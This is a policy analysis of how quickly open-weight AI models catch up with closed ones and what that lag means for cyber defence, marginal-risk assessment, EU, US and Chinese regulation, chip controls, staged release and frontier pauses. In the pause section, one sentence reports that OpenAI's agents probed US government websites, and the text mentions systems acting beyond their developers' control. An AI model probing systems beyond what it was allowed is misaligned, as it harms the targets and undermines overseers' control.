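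Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI weights have no such physical bottleneck, though the chips that run them partly serve as one.

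The buffer can start before the capability exists, if tests show clearly that it is coming:

buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders know what is coming

Defenders can therefore gain time from better forecasts as well as from later open releases. If they foresee a capability three months before a closed model has it, and open models match that model six months after its release, they have nine months to prepare. Toner supports modest delays to open releases for this reason.

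Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. They present it as a complement to limits on diffusion, which become harder to maintain as the number of developers grows and also block useful applications.

### Four to seven months of cyber defence

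AISI describes the lag it measured, four to seven months, as time for defenders to prepare. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made jumps in cyber skill in April 2026, so with that lag the first comparable open-weight models would arrive between August and November. Defenders may have had longer, since Epoch AI's October estimate was at the upper end of that range.

Each extra month before open-weight models catch up can make a large difference. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in widely used software on the day the model is released. The software's maker takes three months to publish a fix, and each month after that, half of the remaining vulnerable systems install it. If an open-weight model can find the same flaw after four months, half of the systems are still vulnerable, compared with about 6% if it takes seven months.

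Some equipment can't be updated on this schedule. If water companies stop their pumps for maintenance once a year, on dates spread evenly over the year, only a third can install the fix within four months and 58% within seven. Replacing industrial controllers that no longer receive fixes takes even longer, as does finding security staff for a small town or rural hospital.

Defenders can use the time available to search their own code with closed models, disable unnecessary remote access, check their backups and rehearse a recovery. Toner also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and paying for defensive tools that use the best models available. She says these are only sketches, since she isn't a cybersecurity expert.

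Some defenders lack access to the best models. Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a small utility may benefit only if its software supplier is one of them. Otherwise it gets a comparable tool at the same time as its attackers, and probably takes longer than they do to learn to use it.

Buffers also overlap, because at the recent pace of closed releases, three or four new leading models arrive during a six-month buffer. Toner is pessimistic about a world that faces several new threats within a few years. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all.

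A model's cost matters as well as its skill. In AISI's long simulated attacks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these runs don't show how often such attacks would succeed against a well-protected company.

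### The argument over openness

Open weights have benefits that other kinds of access only partly provide. AISI's Model Transparency team does safety research that requires the weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and no developer can change or retire the hospital's copy. Competition from open models has probably also made some closed ones cheaper.

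The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues on political grounds that government restrictions are a greater danger than the models. It says open models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information, because people don't depend on a few approved suppliers.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept many of these benefits but think developers can achieve some of them in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access to the weights or giving outsiders more say in how developers run their models. They also expect some highly capable models to become too risky to publish, at least at first. But a developer that chooses which researchers get access may leave out its harshest critics, and giving researchers access doesn't protect the hospital's privacy.

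Open weights only partly reduce the concentration of power. They give many people control over how they use a model, but only a few companies can train the best models, and users without their own servers still depend on someone else to host the model.

The dispute became a public argument between companies in 2026. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* describes a letter in which Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Microsoft and Palantir signed it, but Anthropic declined. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that sufficiently capable open models could help people turn public information into biological weapons. NVIDIA and Anthropic both have money at stake, since open models increase demand for NVIDIA's chips and compete with Anthropic's Claude.

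Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to make such disputes more precise. They ask what extra risk a release adds beyond the risk that already exists, which they call marginal risk. An assessment has to:

1. identify the threat and who would carry it out;
2. estimate the risk without open models;
3. describe the existing defences;
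4. provide evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
6. state its assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) applied its risk assessment framework to earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technologies. It assessed the research and models available at the time, so its finding doesn't settle the question for the models of 2026.

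How much risk an open-weight model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 20 groups want to carry out a certain attack. Each has a 1% chance of success per year with ordinary tools, 2.5% if it also uses a closed model with imperfect safeguards, and 3% if it uses an open-weight model instead. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then 0.2, 0.5 or 0.6. The open-weight model triples the risk compared with ordinary tools, but raises it by only a fifth compared with the closed model.

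Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, each one looks harmless, but together they raise it by 63%. Regulators therefore need a fixed baseline as well, such as the risk before any of these models existed.

An attack with an open-weight model doesn't prove marginal risk either. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers want such models, but estimating the marginal risk also requires knowing how many of the attacks would have succeeded with a closed model, an older open one or no AI at all.

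For cyberattacks, the evidence now supports at least some precautions before release, because independent testers have measured the relevant skills and found few safeguards. For biological weapons, the public evidence is harder to interpret. Toner cites OpenAI's early 2025 statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. With a lag of less than a year, open models should have reached a similar level on such tests by early 2026. But a test result doesn't show that a novice could complete the laboratory work.

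### Duties on developers

Many laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in FLOP. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

| Rule | Threshold | Does it reach the largest Chinese open-weight models? |
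|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Not yet |
| China's draft export controls | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking | Yes, by size or ranking |

The EU's AI Act lets developers who publish a model under a free and open licence skip some of the technical documentation that others must prepare, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

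Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. It can also order them to withdraw or recall a model, but recalling an open-weight model would leave existing copies in use. Foreign developers have the same duties if they offer their models in the EU, though the Commission may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no business there.

Modified models are another gap in the rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so the people who make the riskiest changes may have no duties under these rules.

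California's law makes no exception for open weights. Above its threshold, large developers must publish a safety plan and report critical incidents, but the law doesn't require approval before release. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would impose similar duties nationally and add reviews by independent organisations. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

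All these duties work best on companies with offices, customers and a reputation to lose. They can improve testing before release but can't control what anonymous users do with a model afterwards.

### Chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Toner thinks such controls can't stop someone from running a model on eight chips in a basement but can realistically limit who builds the huge clusters that train frontier models. Kimi K3 can run on a server with about eight chips, so chip controls can do little to limit its use now that its weights are public.

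Tighter export controls on chips might still lengthen the lag of the next open model. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every six months, and tighter controls cut it in half. The developer then reaches each level of computing power six months later, so without other help, a six-month lag becomes a year. In practice, it could make up some of that time by using more efficient methods or distilling closed models, and smuggling weakens the controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped provide restricted chips to China. Members of both parties want stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

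The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* argues that access to computing power matters less as open-weight models spread, and that policymakers should focus on protecting and monitoring the systems people use. This argument holds for models already in circulation, but it undervalues the months by which chip controls may delay the next one.

### Hosts and gateways

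Most people use large open-weight models through a host. A government could require hosts to check who their customers are, watch for signs of an attack and refuse to run certain models. These rules would restore some of the control that developers give up when they release weights, and would cover people who lack the hardware to run the models themselves. But dozens of hosts compete in several countries. A group can also rent chips and install the model itself, so a government would need rules for cloud companies too. Closer monitoring would also reduce the privacy that attracts many legitimate users.

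The American proposals on Chinese models mostly aim to reduce adoption by law-abiding companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Two Republican committee chairs want to go further and bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, runs its Chinese models only through American hosts.

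In 2025, the Commerce Department also examined placing Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on a report by Axios. The list mainly restricts what American companies may supply to listed firms, so it wouldn't clearly stop anyone from downloading published weights.

These measures could make American companies less dependent on Chinese developers. They would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals wouldn't disclose which models they use or bid for government contracts.

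### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer lets a few testers or paying customers use a model before publishing the weights, so that it can find dangerous abilities while it still controls every copy. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a trade to encourage staged release in the United States. Leading developers would get the antitrust protection they want in order to cooperate on security, and in return they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since they have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough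 to publish.

Staged release is the governance measure best suited to open-weight models because it applies while the developer can still choose whether to publish the weights. Its weakness is that the least cautious capable developer determines when attackers get access. If five developers hold back equivalent models for three months and a sixth publishes immediately, attackers can use the sixth model right away.

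### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration supports American open-weight models as a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic and as competition for China. In August 2026 it showed companies a plan for voluntary government tests of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan leaves out open models. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that the government might still review an open-weight model later if its abilities increased sharply.

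If the concern is irreversibility, this exemption is backwards. An open-weight model needs testing before release because its weights can't be recalled, whereas developers can still change a closed model if a later test finds a problem. The exemption does little practical harm as long as American open models trail the frontier, but it would do more if one caught up.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models, since most of the capable ones are now Chinese. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill that advanced in Congress in September, would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* calls this a double standard. Safer American models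 would help users who want safe models, but attackers could still choose less safe ones.

China's policy became more cautious during 2026. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best Chinese models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). President Xi Jinping called for more open source in a speech later that month, but the same speech called for security and control, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Some observers nonetheless took the speech as a firm commitment to open weights.

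On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence to export the weights or source code of a model that meets any of the three thresholds in the table. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the draft rules would also ban exports of certain AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

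ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, and expects the next releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai to exceed that size. But the draft rules exempt technology that is already public, and exports of open-source technology may qualify for automatic approval. It is less clear how regulators would treat the first publication of a new model's weights. ChinaTalk notes that an interim registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open release. Developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

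The draft treats closed access more leniently. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through its developer's service without an export licence, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the plan as a proposal. If Beijing applies the plan strictly to new weights, it could slow the spread of capable open models more than any American measure, because most of them come from China.

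### Would a pause at the frontier help?

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for slower AI development. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists Amodei's three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

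A common objection is that open developers would simply catch up. Whether a pause still helps depends on its length and on how much followers rely on the leaders. Let L be the usual lag, P the length of a pause in closed training, and d the followers' dependence. If d is 0, followers continue at their old speed. If d is 1, every month of the pause delays them by a month as well. For a capability that the closed developers haven't reached yet,

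buffer after the pause = L − (1 − d) × P

Suppose a closed model would reach the capability in month 1 and an open one in month 7, and closed developers pause for four months:

| Dependence d | Closed model | Open-weight model | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 5 | Month 7 | 2 months |
| 0.5 | Month 5 | Month 9 | 4 months |
| 1 | Month 5 | Month 11 | 6 months |

If followers are fully independent, the pause gives defenders four months less to prepare, because closed developers discover the capability later but it still reaches the public on the original date. For capabilities that closed models already have, the pause doesn't shorten this preparation time, and lengthens it only if followers slow down.

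The main reason for a pause, however, is that the most advanced systems may act in ways their developers can't control, rather than that people may misuse them. Amodei's proposals and OpenAI's decision concern these systems. Toner excludes this danger from her argument because she doubts that society could adapt to it in the same way. If closed developers paused for less time than the lag, the world's most capable models would stay at the same level throughout the pause, whatever open developers did. With a lag of six to eight months, closed developers could use a three-month pause to improve safeguards and still be ahead when it ended. During a pause of a year or more, followers might catch up and overtake them.

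They would probably slow down as they got closer, because a long pause would give them fewer new closed models to learn from. The largest Chinese training runs also use only about a third of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, so overtaking the leaders would take longer than following them. But nobody has measured d, and developers that have made their own discoveries would not stop.

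Some companies have shown signs of voluntary restraint. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen private. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber and biological abilities would reach a point where they could do real harm. These measures limit what companies release, but none of them pauses training, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

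A longer pause would therefore need an agreement with China. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Toner thinks features built into chips are a promising way to verify such an agreement, though they still need a lot of technical work. It is also much easier to check for large training runs than to check what people do with downloaded weights, because the runs need thousands of chips in a few places.

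Even without an agreement, closed developers can delay the release of a finished model and let defenders use it first. If defenders get it three months before the public and open developers need six months of access to its outputs to match it, the buffer is nine months. If open developers don't need its outputs, the buffer stays at six. Unlike a pause in training, a delayed release never shortens the buffer, but it doesn't address the risks of a model already running inside the company.
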